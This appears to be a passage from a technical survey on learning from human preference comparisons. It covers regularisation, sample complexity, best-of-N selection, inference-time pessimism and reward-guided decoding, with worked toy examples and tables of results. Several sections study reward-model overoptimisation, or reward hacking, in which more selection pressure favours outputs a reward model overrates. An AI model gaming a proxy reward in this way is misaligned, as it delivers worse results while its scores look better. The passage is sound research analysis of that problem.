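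The 1/ε rate also applies to maximising J, not average utility. If the frozen model produces the best output with probability p, the tilted distribution's average utility can fall short of the best by up to β · log(1/p). To come within about 2ε of the best utility by maximising J, we could set β = ε/log(1/p), but then 1/(βε) equals log(1/p)/ε², which is no better than a 1/ε² rate. The 1/ε rate is therefore useful only to someone who wants to stay near the frozen model for its own sake, perhaps because it writes coherent text.

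### Doing without pessimism

Pessimism is hard to apply to large neural networks because nobody can compute the exact set of utilities that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the frozen model can partly replace it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) supports this by proving that plugging the maximum-likelihood û into the formula for the tilted distribution also achieves the 1/ε rate. If utilities run from 0 to 1, tilting can't multiply any output's probability by more than exp(1/β), so every distribution the method might choose has some coverage. In the paper's experiments, this simple approach did about as well as more elaborate ones.

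This bound requires exp(1/β) times as many comparisons, as *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) notes when comparing the known bounds. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The pessimistic bounds depend on how well the frozen model covers the tilted distribution, while this one is based on the worst coverage the penalty permits. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) finds the same trade-off for rewards given at each step.

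Another option is to replace the KL penalty with the χ²-divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more severely. Zhao and colleagues show that this gives a rate of log N/(βε) without pessimism or any coverage factor. An error in û can multiply an output's probability many times under a KL penalty, whereas the extra probability under a χ² penalty is at most about π_ref(y)/β times the error, so overrating a rare output has little effect. Their simulations and a test with images of handwritten digits showed this difference. In one simulation, changing how well the data covered the best policy left a consistent gap under the KL penalty but made little difference under the χ² penalty once there was enough data.

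But the best policy for the easier problem also stays closer to the frozen model. In the toy model at β = 1, the best policy under the χ² penalty makes BB 2.6 times as likely as the frozen model does, compared with 4.1 times under the KL penalty. Poor coverage matters less under the χ² penalty partly because the policy makes less use of rare outputs.

### What remains loose

Ji and colleagues come close to settling the question for S prompts with A possible outputs each, when every output has a separate score and the labels are noisy scores. With n labels, the smallest achievable shortfall in J is about

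S · A · C∞ / (βn) if n is above roughly S · A · C∞/β²,

and √(S · A · C∞ / n) below that. C∞ is again the worst-case coverage coefficient, here for the tilted distribution. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms in both ranges.

The hardest problems differ between large and small β. When β is large, the tilted distribution still produces many different outputs, so small errors about all of them add up. When β is small, only the best outputs matter, and the construction behind the lower bound has about a third of the outputs tied for best. Earlier constructions with a single best output missed a factor of √A.

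No budget is large enough to use this result for language models, because A is astronomically large. We have to rely on bounds for reward models that share information between outputs, and those upper and lower bounds still differ. The upper bound contains D² · log N and the lower bound contains C∞ · log N, and neither D² nor C∞ is always within a constant factor of the other. When Ji and colleagues apply the general upper bound to separate scores, it is too large by a factor of S · A. For comparisons, Wu and colleagues' upper bound includes the factor of exp(B), but their lower bound does not.

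### When only the top answer matters

Best-of-N only needs to pick the right winner, which can be easier than estimating the whole tilted distribution. For example, if we only have to decide whether AA is better than AB, we go wrong only if AB wins at least half of n comparisons. The chance of this is at most 0.89^n, or 9% for 20 comparisons and about 0.25% for 50. Once the order is right, any remaining error in the utility difference doesn't affect the choice.

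Kang (2026) proves a general result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. If the estimated utility û is fitted by maximum likelihood to n comparisons of the frozen model's outputs, the expected loss from returning the output with the highest û falls exponentially with n. About log(1/ε) comparisons are then enough to bring the expected loss down to ε, and the method doesn't need pessimism.

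The main assumption is that for every prompt, the best output beats every other output the frozen model can produce by at least some fixed margin. This has to hold for every utility under consideration, not just the true one. Kang defends the assumption as restricting attention to differences users would notice. But a language model that can produce an excellent answer can nearly always produce the same answer with one comma moved, and the margin between them is close to zero. The assumption is more natural for short answers, or if we count equivalent answers as one output.

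The theorem also doesn't give the constant in front of log(1/ε). The proof shows only that the rate of decline is positive, and it must be low if the frozen model rarely produces the outputs that distinguish one winner from another.

The table compares these goals. The third column shows how the number of comparisons depends on ε and β. It leaves out all other factors, including coverage and the complexity of the utility, so it doesn't give the total number needed.

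| Goal | Growth with accuracy | ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average utility | 1/ε² | 10,000 | The data cover the best policy |
| Best J with a KL penalty | 1/(βε) once ε is below β | 1,000 | The data cover the tilted distribution |
| Best J with a χ² penalty | 1/(βε) | 1,000 | None on coverage |
| Top-ranked output | log(1/ε) | 4.6 | Every prompt has a clear winner |

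### Learning which answers are acceptable

The clear-winner assumption isn't necessary if many answers are equally good and we need only one of them. Hanneke and colleagues study this case, including both the labels and the test-time draws it requires. As before, utilities are 1 or 0, and each draw from the frozen model is acceptable with probability at least γ. Each training example, called a slate, consists of a prompt, k outputs from the frozen model and a label for each output. For a new prompt, the learner sees k fresh outputs and must pick an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

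Whether this is possible depends on the class of utilities we consider in advance. Take d pairs of outputs, where both outputs in a pair respond to the same prompt. Suppose that however we choose a winner in each pair, some utility in the class accepts all d winners and rejects all d losers. Then we can't infer anything about the winners of some pairs from the winners of the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

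In the toy model, suppose we know only that the judge accepts either the outputs with matching tokens or the ones with different tokens. The dimension is then 1, because comparing AA with AB shows which kind the judge accepts. If the judge might accept any combination of the four outputs, the dimension is 2, because the comparisons of AA with AB and BA with BB are independent, and a third pair would have to reuse an output. If there are infinitely many prompts and the acceptable outputs for one are unrelated to those for another, the dimension is infinite. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable exactly when its dimension is finite.

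The method learns to compare outputs instead of scoring them. It takes two outputs at random from each training slate and discards the pair if both are acceptable or neither is. From the remaining pairs, it learns a rule that predicts which of two outputs is acceptable. For a new prompt, the method applies this rule to every pair among the k candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins.

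This tournament works even if the rule chooses arbitrarily between equally good candidates and its choices form cycles. Suppose there is at least one acceptable candidate and B unacceptable ones, and the rule always prefers an acceptable candidate to an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then has at least B wins. An unacceptable candidate has at most B − 1, because it can beat only the other unacceptable ones. The winner is therefore acceptable.

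Two things can go wrong, and the proof allows each a probability of ε/2. There may be no acceptable candidate, which

k ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/ε)

draws make unlikely enough. Or the rule may be wrong about some mixed pair. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so its error rate on a random pair has to be at most ε/(k(k − 1)). Learning a rule this accurate takes a number of labelled slates m of order

(k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)),

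up to logarithmic factors.

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, k is 10 × log 40 ≈ 36.9, so we need 37 candidates. They form 666 pairs, and the rule may be wrong on only about 1 random pair in 27,000. The factor k²/ε is 27,380. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 356,000 slates before constants and logarithms. The full bound also multiplies d by the square of log(dk/ε), which is about 79 here and raises the figure to 22 million.

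These numbers are almost certainly far too high. The k² comes from requiring the rule to judge all 666 pairs correctly, although the tournament can often succeed despite a few mistakes. The lower bound in the paper rules out learning only when d is more than 4mk², so it doesn't require even one slate in this example. Hanneke and colleagues leave the true rate open. The method also needs less labelling than it seems to, because it uses only two outputs from each training slate and the judge could skip the other 35. At γ = 0.1, though, only about 18% of random pairs contain exactly one acceptable output.

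### Where learning a binary reward fails

Hanneke and colleagues give two examples in which a learner fails if it first learns which outputs are acceptable and then returns any output that the learned reward accepts. In both examples the alignment dimension is zero, which means that choosing well requires no training data.

In the first example, each prompt has two possible answers, say a plain one and the same answer with a joke added. The plain answer is always acceptable, while the joke is acceptable for some prompts, with no pattern to which ones. Returning the plain answer whenever it is among the candidates therefore always works. But a binary reward that fits the training data perfectly may still accept the joke for every new prompt. Both answers then score 1, and if ties go to the joke, the result may be wrong every time. This happens because the learner tries to predict whether the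 joke is acceptable, which is impossible, although learning which answer is safer would be enough.

A fixed tie-breaking rule would solve that example, but the second one is harder for a binary reward. Suppose there are 101 possible answers ordered by length, and each prompt has its own unknown length limit, beyond which answers are unacceptable. The frozen model produces either the longest acceptable answer or the next longer one, with equal probability. If both are among the candidates, the shorter one is right. To always pick it, a binary reward would have to score every answer above the next longer one, which is impossible with two values. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on the list and ties are broken at random, no fixed binary reward picks correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

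A real-valued score, such as minus the length, solves this example immediately, so the paper leaves open whether learning a real-valued reward and then optimising it would always be enough. The examples are a warning against training a model to predict "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and using only its yes-or-no answer. They are not evidence against the reward models that engineers fit to comparisons, because those give real-valued scores.

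Pessimism solves the second example too, because the shortest candidate is the only one within every possible limit. But it fails in a third example, which is like the one with jokes except that for one unknown prompt the joke is always acceptable and the plain answer may not be. For any new prompt, the plain answer is unacceptable under some remaining utility and the joke is unacceptable under another. A learner that returns only what is acceptable under every remaining utility therefore has nothing to return, even though preferring the plain answer would be right for every prompt except possibly one.

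All of this assumes that the labels are never wrong and that one of the utilities under consideration explains them exactly. With noisy preferences, even defining the problem is harder. Hanneke and colleagues suggest requiring that the chosen output be preferred, with high probability, to a fresh draw from the frozen model. But when outputs are not simply good or bad, the single number γ no longer describes how good the frozen model is, and they leave this case open as well.

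### Real label budgets

These theorems leave constants unspecified and describe the worst case, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many comparisons to collect. Suppose the features are a hidden representation of 4,096 numbers, which is typical of a model with 8 billion parameters. With 1,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 2, as large as the toy model's whole range of utilities. But Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If 50 directions accounted for nearly all the differences between answers, setting d to 50 would reduce √(d/n) to about 0.22.

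The formulas are more useful for extrapolating from a pilot study. If the error in predicted utility differences falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as comparisons increase from 1,000 to 4,000, then at the 1/√n rate, 16,000 would reduce it to 0.1. This extrapolation applies only to prompts and outputs like those in the pilot. Answers that the frozen model rarely gives will have larger errors and need separate tests.

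Careless labels increase the number of comparisons needed. Wu and colleagues show that if a fraction q of the judge's choices are flipped at random, on top of the ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, n comparisons are about as informative as (1 − 2q)² · n comparisons without the flips. This is 64% of n at q = 0.1 and 25% at q = 0.25. The calculation assumes that we know q and include it in the likelihood.

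They deliberately flip labels to protect the labelers' privacy. In one experiment they flipped about 12%, 38% or 47.5% of 38,821 comparisons and otherwise trained a small Llama model in the usual way. By the formula, the data were then worth about 22,500, 2,300 and 97 unflipped comparisons. The trained models' win rates were 60.7%, 55.4% and 53.0%, compared with 53.8% for the starting model, so training on the nearly random labels brought no improvement.

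Counting comparisons can also overstate how much independent information there is. A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise choices, but they all come from one judge reading one set of answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from rankings split into pairs this way. Zhu and colleagues prove that training on the pairs and using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood both recover the right weights, but that the full likelihood, which needs a different loss but no extra labels, has a smaller error when there are many rankings.

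Nearly every guarantee here assumes that the reward model can represent the true utility. If it can't, the error eventually stops falling as comparisons are added, and a pilot study that ended before that point would not reveal the problem.

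## Choosing among complete outputs with a learned utility

Once we have a reward model û, we can use it to pick one of the frozen model's outputs. We no longer update û, so its errors remain, and we only have to decide how many outputs to draw and which one to return.

### The best of N draws

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws, needs only the text of the outputs, not the model's weights or probabilities.

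In the toy model, BB is among N draws with probability 1 − 0.98^N, which is 18% for N = 10, 64% for N = 50 and 95% for N = 149. If û ranks the outputs correctly, best-of-N returns BB whenever it appears. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of every other output too. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no other output has the same score as y, best-of-N returns y with probability

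F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

because none of the N draws may score above y and at least one must be y itself. For N = 4, this gives 0.98⁴ − 0.58⁴ ≈ 0.81 for AA and 0.08 for BB. Four draws therefore raise the average utility from 0.44 to 0.96.

The distance from the frozen model grows slowly with N:

KL(best-of-N ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

Suppose every output is very rare and no two have the same score. Let U be the share of the frozen model's draws that score below a given output. Best-of-N is N · U^(N−1) times as likely as the frozen model to return that output. For a single draw, U is uniform between 0 and 1, so for the best of N draws the average of log U is −1/N. The log of the likelihood ratio, averaged over best-of-N outputs, is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

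Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. The gap between it and the true KL divergence can grow without limit. In the toy model, best-of-N gets closer to always outputting BB as N grows, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 50 ≈ 3.9, while the formula keeps rising. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is usually true for long answers but often false for short ones.

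*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound for more general outputs, along with bounds on other divergences. One of these implies that the average coverage coefficient C of best-of-N is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. This bound on C limits the harm that errors in û can cause.

Best-of-N also gains a lot of utility for how far it diverges from the frozen model. In the toy model, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.49 and an average utility of 0.96. The highest average utility any policy can reach at that divergence is 1.00, which the tilted distribution achieves.

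### Why more draws can hurt

Now suppose û still gives BB a score of 2, but the judge finds BB worthless. The reward model is then wrong about only 2% of the frozen model's outputs.

| N | Returns AA | Returns BB | Average score under û | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 85% | 11% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 36% | 64% | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 149 | 5% | 95% | 1.95 | 0.05 |

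With six draws, BB seldom appears, and û is mostly useful for ranking AA above AB and BA. With 149 draws, BB nearly always appears and gets the highest score. The average score rises with the number of draws, so nobody could detect the problem from the scores. This problem, called overoptimisation or reward hacking, is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

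As with the rare outputs that won a single lucky comparison, taking the maximum over many draws favours whatever û overrates. But this alone doesn't make quality fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain. Suppose that the score is the true utility plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. On average, a fraction

Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(noise))

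of any gain in score is then a real gain in utility. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. The score becomes increasingly overoptimistic, but the expected utility still rises with every extra draw.

Quality falls only if û becomes less accurate among the outputs it scores highest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better, which may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They think such failures, on outputs unlike those in the training data, caused most of the decline they measured.

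### Measuring the decline

Earlier researchers had often noticed overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used the smaller models for best-of-N selection and recorded the gold reward of the selected answers.

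Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the frozen model. The average gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. They calculated the KL divergence from N with the expression that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. This doesn't undermine the fit, which can be read as a relation between gold reward and N, but d may overstate the true distance for prompts with short answers.

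With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and then declined less steeply, and both a and b changed smoothly with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger frozen model gained less from best-of-N because its ordinary answers were already better. Surprisingly, it was no more prone to overoptimisation, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

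The main limitation is the artificial judge. The gold model and the small reward models had the same architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than a reward model's and a person's would be. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what judges choose and what they want.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affects the result, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and chose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the best N for each reward model, the gain in gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to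 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

Their theory assumes that utilities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all outputs suit any given prompt. No policy within a KL divergence of K from the frozen model can then gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The part with M arises because the judge has seen at most 2M outputs. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n). In this model, we know nothing about the outputs the judge never saw, so choosing one brings no gain on average. Moving further from the frozen model therefore helps only until K reaches about log(pM).

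The experiments support the shape of this curve better than they support the explanation for it. Real reward models score new outputs from their features, which the theory represents only through p. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fitted hardly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), although it fitted significantly better for the larger ones. The theory also explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its proof uses a reward model that scores each output at its expected utility given the comparisons, so the scores are right on average, even for the outputs it ranks highest.

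### Choosing N from logged ratings

A developer can't find the best N from the scores, because they keep rising as N grows. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model, the average score of the chosen solutions rose with N, but the share of them that were correct peaked and then fell.

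The developer may already have a log of ordinary answers, one for each prompt, with a user's rating or a check of whether the answer was correct. Schweisthal and colleagues use such a log to estimate how well best-of-N would do. They weight each logged answer by the probability that best-of-N returns it, divided by the probability that the frozen model does. Such a ratio normally requires the model's probabilities, but for best-of-N it depends only on how the answer ranks among fresh draws. If exact repeats are rare, the weight is about N · F^(N−1), where F is the share of fresh draws that score lower. For N = 8, an answer that outscores 90% of fresh draws gets a weight of 3.8, and one that outscores half of them gets 0.06.

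The average rating under these weights is noisy because a few high-ranking answers dominate it. The full method therefore predicts ratings with a model and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. With enough logged answers, the estimate is reliable even if the predictions are poor.

One can then choose the N with the highest estimated rating. A safer rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw for each candidate N, and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it returns a single draw. For large logs, the probability that this rule does worse than the frozen model is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

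Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K with a strong model (Qwen3.5-4B) and a weak reward model, a pairing in which overoptimisation is a particular danger. Always using N = 256 often made the answers worse, and so did choosing N from predicted ratings without the correction. Both rules did much better, and the safer one made fewer harmful choices. But the estimates become imprecise when N is large, because few logged answers resemble those best-of-N would return. In a simulation, the confidence interval was almost nine times as wide for N = 256 as for N = 8.

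### The best any method can do

Could a better selection rule avoid the problem altogether? Huang and colleagues, whose coverage coefficients appeared earlier, work out how much is possible. They measure the quality of û for a given prompt by its average squared error on the frozen model's outputs,

ε_RM² = E_{y∼π_ref}[(û(x,y) − u(x,y))²].

A method can draw as many outputs as it likes and see their scores and their probabilities under the frozen model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method and any C of at least 16 that the frozen model allows, there is a problem in which some policy with coverage coefficient at most C has an average utility at least

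(1/4) · √(C · ε_RM²)

higher than the method's. For C = 16 and ε_RM² = 0.01, this loss is 0.1.

An example makes this plausible. Suppose the frozen model produces 16 outputs with equal probability, and û gives them all the same score. That score is right for 15 of them, but the other is worth 0.4 more. The average squared error is 0.4²/16 = 0.01, and the policy that always returns the better output has C = 16. The scores and probabilities don't distinguish that output, so if it is equally likely to be any of the 16, every method loses 0.4 × 15/16 = 0.375 on average. Reducing this loss would require more information from the judge, not more draws.

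Best-of-N can do considerably worse than this limit. If utilities and scores lie between 0 and R_max, and N is at least a constant times C · log(R_max/ε_RM), Huang and colleagues bound its loss relative to a policy with coverage C by a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²).

The part that shrinks as N grows is the loss from drawing too few outputs to find good ones. The part that grows with N is the loss from overoptimisation, and its size follows from the coverage of best-of-N itself. That coverage coefficient is at most about N/2, so the average error of û on the returned outputs can reach about √(N/2) times ε_RM.

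With R_max = 1, C = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, and ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.24 for N = 20, 0.14 for N = 86, 0.32 for N = 1,000 and 1 for N = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. Even at the best N, the bound is far above √(C · ε_RM²) = 0.02.

A better proof could not close this gap. With the best N, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε_RM^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good average coverage in which best-of-N loses at least about that much. If ε_RM is 0.001, then ε_RM^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. The difficulty is that N must be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid overrated ones.

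The result is much better when the worst-case coefficient C∞ is small. About C∞ · log(R_max/ε_RM) draws then reduce the loss to roughly √(C∞ · ε_RM²), again ignoring logarithms. Tasks with right and wrong answers are the clearest case. If the frozen model is right with probability q, a policy that produces only its right answers, in their original proportions, makes each of them 1/q times as likely. Because that factor is the same for every right answer, C∞ = C and a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

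### Limiting the weight of high scores

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which leaves N to control the amount of computation and uses a separate number β to control how far to trust û. Its target is the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² penalty described earlier. This policy has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (û(x,y) − λ)/β},

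where the normalising constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. To sample from it:

1. Draw N outputs from the frozen model and score them. Find the λ for which the average of max{0, (û − λ)/β} over these outputs is 1. A computer can do this quickly by sorting the scores.
2. Give each output the weight w = max{0, (û − λ)/β}. Outputs that score below λ get a weight of zero.
3. Go through N draws in order, and accept each with probability w/W, where W = (R_max − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted. If there is none, return one more draw.

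In the toy model with β = 0.25, λ is about 0.45 and W is about 6.2.

| Output | Score under û | Frozen probability | Weight | Chance of acceptance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.40 | 2.19 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| AB | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 2 | 0.02 | 6.19 | 1 | 0.12 |

The method accepts an output after about six draws on average. If BB is worthless, the average true utility is 0.88, compared with 0.05 for best-of-N at N = 149, and more draws only bring the method's result closer to the same target. Huang and colleagues prove in general that for a fixed β, the method's loss stays below a fixed bound however large N becomes. Performance can still decline somewhat within that bound if it is high by chance at small N.

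The same rejection procedure can sample from the ordinary tilted distribution. We accept each draw with probability exp((û − R_max)/β), which doesn't require knowing Z. But an output's weight now grows exponentially with its score instead of linearly. At β = 0.25, the tilted distribution therefore returns BB 73% of the time, so if BB is worthless, the average true utility is only 0.27. Sampling can also take far longer. When scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution may need up to e^10 (about 22,000) draws on average for each accepted output, while the χ² version needs at most 11.

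The approximation described earlier, which picks one of N draws with probability proportional to exp(û/β), is called soft best-of-N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the loss of both soft and ordinary best-of-N. The bound for ordinary best-of-N grows with the largest error that û makes on any output, however rare that output is. In the paper's experiments, soft best-of-N reduced overoptimisation when the reward model was weak.

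InferenceTimePessimism loses at most a constant times √(C · ε_RM²) when β has its best value, ε_RM/√C. This bound matches the limit for any method. A developer knows neither C nor ε_RM, however, so β needs tuning just as N does for best-of-N. The method also needs more draws, on the order of R_max · √C/ε_RM. This number grows as 1/ε_RM, compared with 1/ε_RM^(2/3) for best-of-N with the best N. Huang and colleagues prove that no method with fewer than about 1/ε_RM draws can reach the limit on every problem.

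Distrusting high scores lowers average utility when those scores are right. If the judge really values BB at 2, the method in the table has an average utility of 1.12, compared with 1.95 for best-of-149.

### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, on harder competition-style problems from MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and used four reward models of different quality. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the frozen model, in percent. Best-of-N used N = 8,192 throughout, and InferenceTimePessimism could draw up to the same number of answers and used the best β.

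| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, best-of-N with so many draws made both language models perform worse than if they had answered once. Pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, the largest, pessimism was unnecessary and deprived Mistral-7B of much of the possible gain. Huang and colleagues found that, on one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct solution, so extra draws could only help there.

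The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because β was tuned but N was not. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They suggest this is because every answer in these tests was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. The methods might perform differently on a test with finer differences in quality, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Their small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show whether the methods differ there.

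Pessimism's practical advantage is mostly that it is harder to misuse. Its accuracy hardly fell as N grew, and a range of values of β reduced overoptimisation, though eliminating it usually took some tuning. A developer who can check answers on a sample of typical prompts could tune N instead and keep the simpler method.

### Average utility or win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the theoretical case against best-of-N depends on the wrong measures of error and success. Doubling every score changes ε_RM² but doesn't change which output best-of-N returns. And if judges only compare outputs, they never observe the numerical utility whose average is the theory's objective. The paper instead measures the error of û by how often û and the true utility disagree about which of two random outputs is better. It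 measures success by the win rate, the probability that the returned output is better than a fresh draw from the frozen model, with ties counting half.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-N against a fresh draw is at most N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4. Best-of-N reaches this bound if û is perfect and there are no ties, because a fresh draw then beats the best of N only if it is the best of all N + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(N + 1).

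Sriraman and Block prove that when û is imperfect, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, while Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. This may help explain why best-of-N does so well in practice. Too many draws can still lower the win rate, so they propose a variant that penalises a policy for any probability it gives an output in excess of M times the frozen model's probability, where M is a chosen limit. With a suitable penalty, this variant is also optimal and doesn't get worse as N grows.

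Win rate is a sensible measure when people will evaluate the system by it, but it ignores how bad the losses are. Suppose that û still gives BB a score of 2 in the toy model, while the judge considers BB the worst output. Best-of-6 then has a win rate of 69% whether BB's utility is −1 or −100. But its average utility falls from 0.73 to −10.6, because it returns BB 11% of the time.

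## Guiding generation token by token with a utility for complete outputs

Best-of-N can't use the reward model until an output is complete, so the frozen model finishes each answer even when the first sentence has already ruled out a good result. When good outputs are rare, nearly all the tokens it generates are wasted. Getting one BB from the toy model takes 50 draws on average, or 100 tokens. If we could reject a bad token as soon as it appeared, we would need about 5 draws to get a first B and 10 more to get a second, for a total of 15 tokens.

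*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the saving can grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the earlier example of 20 coin flips with only one right sequence, drawing whole outputs takes about a million attempts, while accepting or rejecting each letter as it appears takes about 40 letters. But to judge each letter as it appears, we need to know how good the finished output is likely to be.

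### The exact rule for the next token

Under the tilted distribution, β times a token's log-ratio equals the change in the soft prefix value V when we add that token. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives a rule for generating text:

π_β(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β),

where s′ is the prefix s with token a added. Choosing every token by this rule samples exactly from the tilted distribution. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so a program can leave it out and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

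In the toy model with β = 1, A has a soft value of 0.62 and B has 0.49. The rule raises the chance of starting with A from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers the chance of starting with B to 0.18. After a B, it raises the chance of another B from 0.10 to 0.45. This gives BB the correct probability, 0.18 × 0.45 ≈ 0.08.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule needs a value for each. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes the usual approximation, which scores only the k tokens to which the frozen model assigns the highest probability.

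Many methods also replace the soft value with the average utility of the completions, which is easier to learn. In the toy model, this average is 0.5 after A and 0.2 after B. Greedy guidance always takes the token with the highest value, so it starts with A and never reaches BB. Putting the averages into the formula and sampling produces BB only 7% of the time at β = 0.25, compared with 73% for the exact rule. The average after B is calculated as if the frozen model will choose the next token unaided, but guidance will steer that token too, almost always towards another B.

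### Scoring unfinished text with a reward model for finished text

ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guides generation by adding an ordinary reward model's score for each candidate prefix to the token's log-probability. However, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on complete outputs may give prefixes arbitrary scores. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only complete outputs, so changing a prefix's score doesn't change the loss. A reward model could fit every comparison perfectly and still score every prefix zero, in which case guidance would have no effect until the last token. At β = 0.25, the toy model would then produce BB 20% of the time instead of 73%.

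Real networks give related texts related scores, so their scores for prefixes may still be informative. But *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that an ordinary reward model's score for the first third of an answer had little correlation with its score for the whole answer, even when the cut came at the end of a sentence.

Rashid and colleagues fix the shortcut without collecting new labels, using a method they call PARGS. They cut both answers in each comparison to the same length, repeat this for many lengths, and assume that the winner's prefix beats the loser's. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that an answer starting with one prefix beats an answer starting with the other. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model on 100 prompts. The guided methods used ten candidates for each token.

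| Task and frozen model | Unguided | ARGS | PARGS | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

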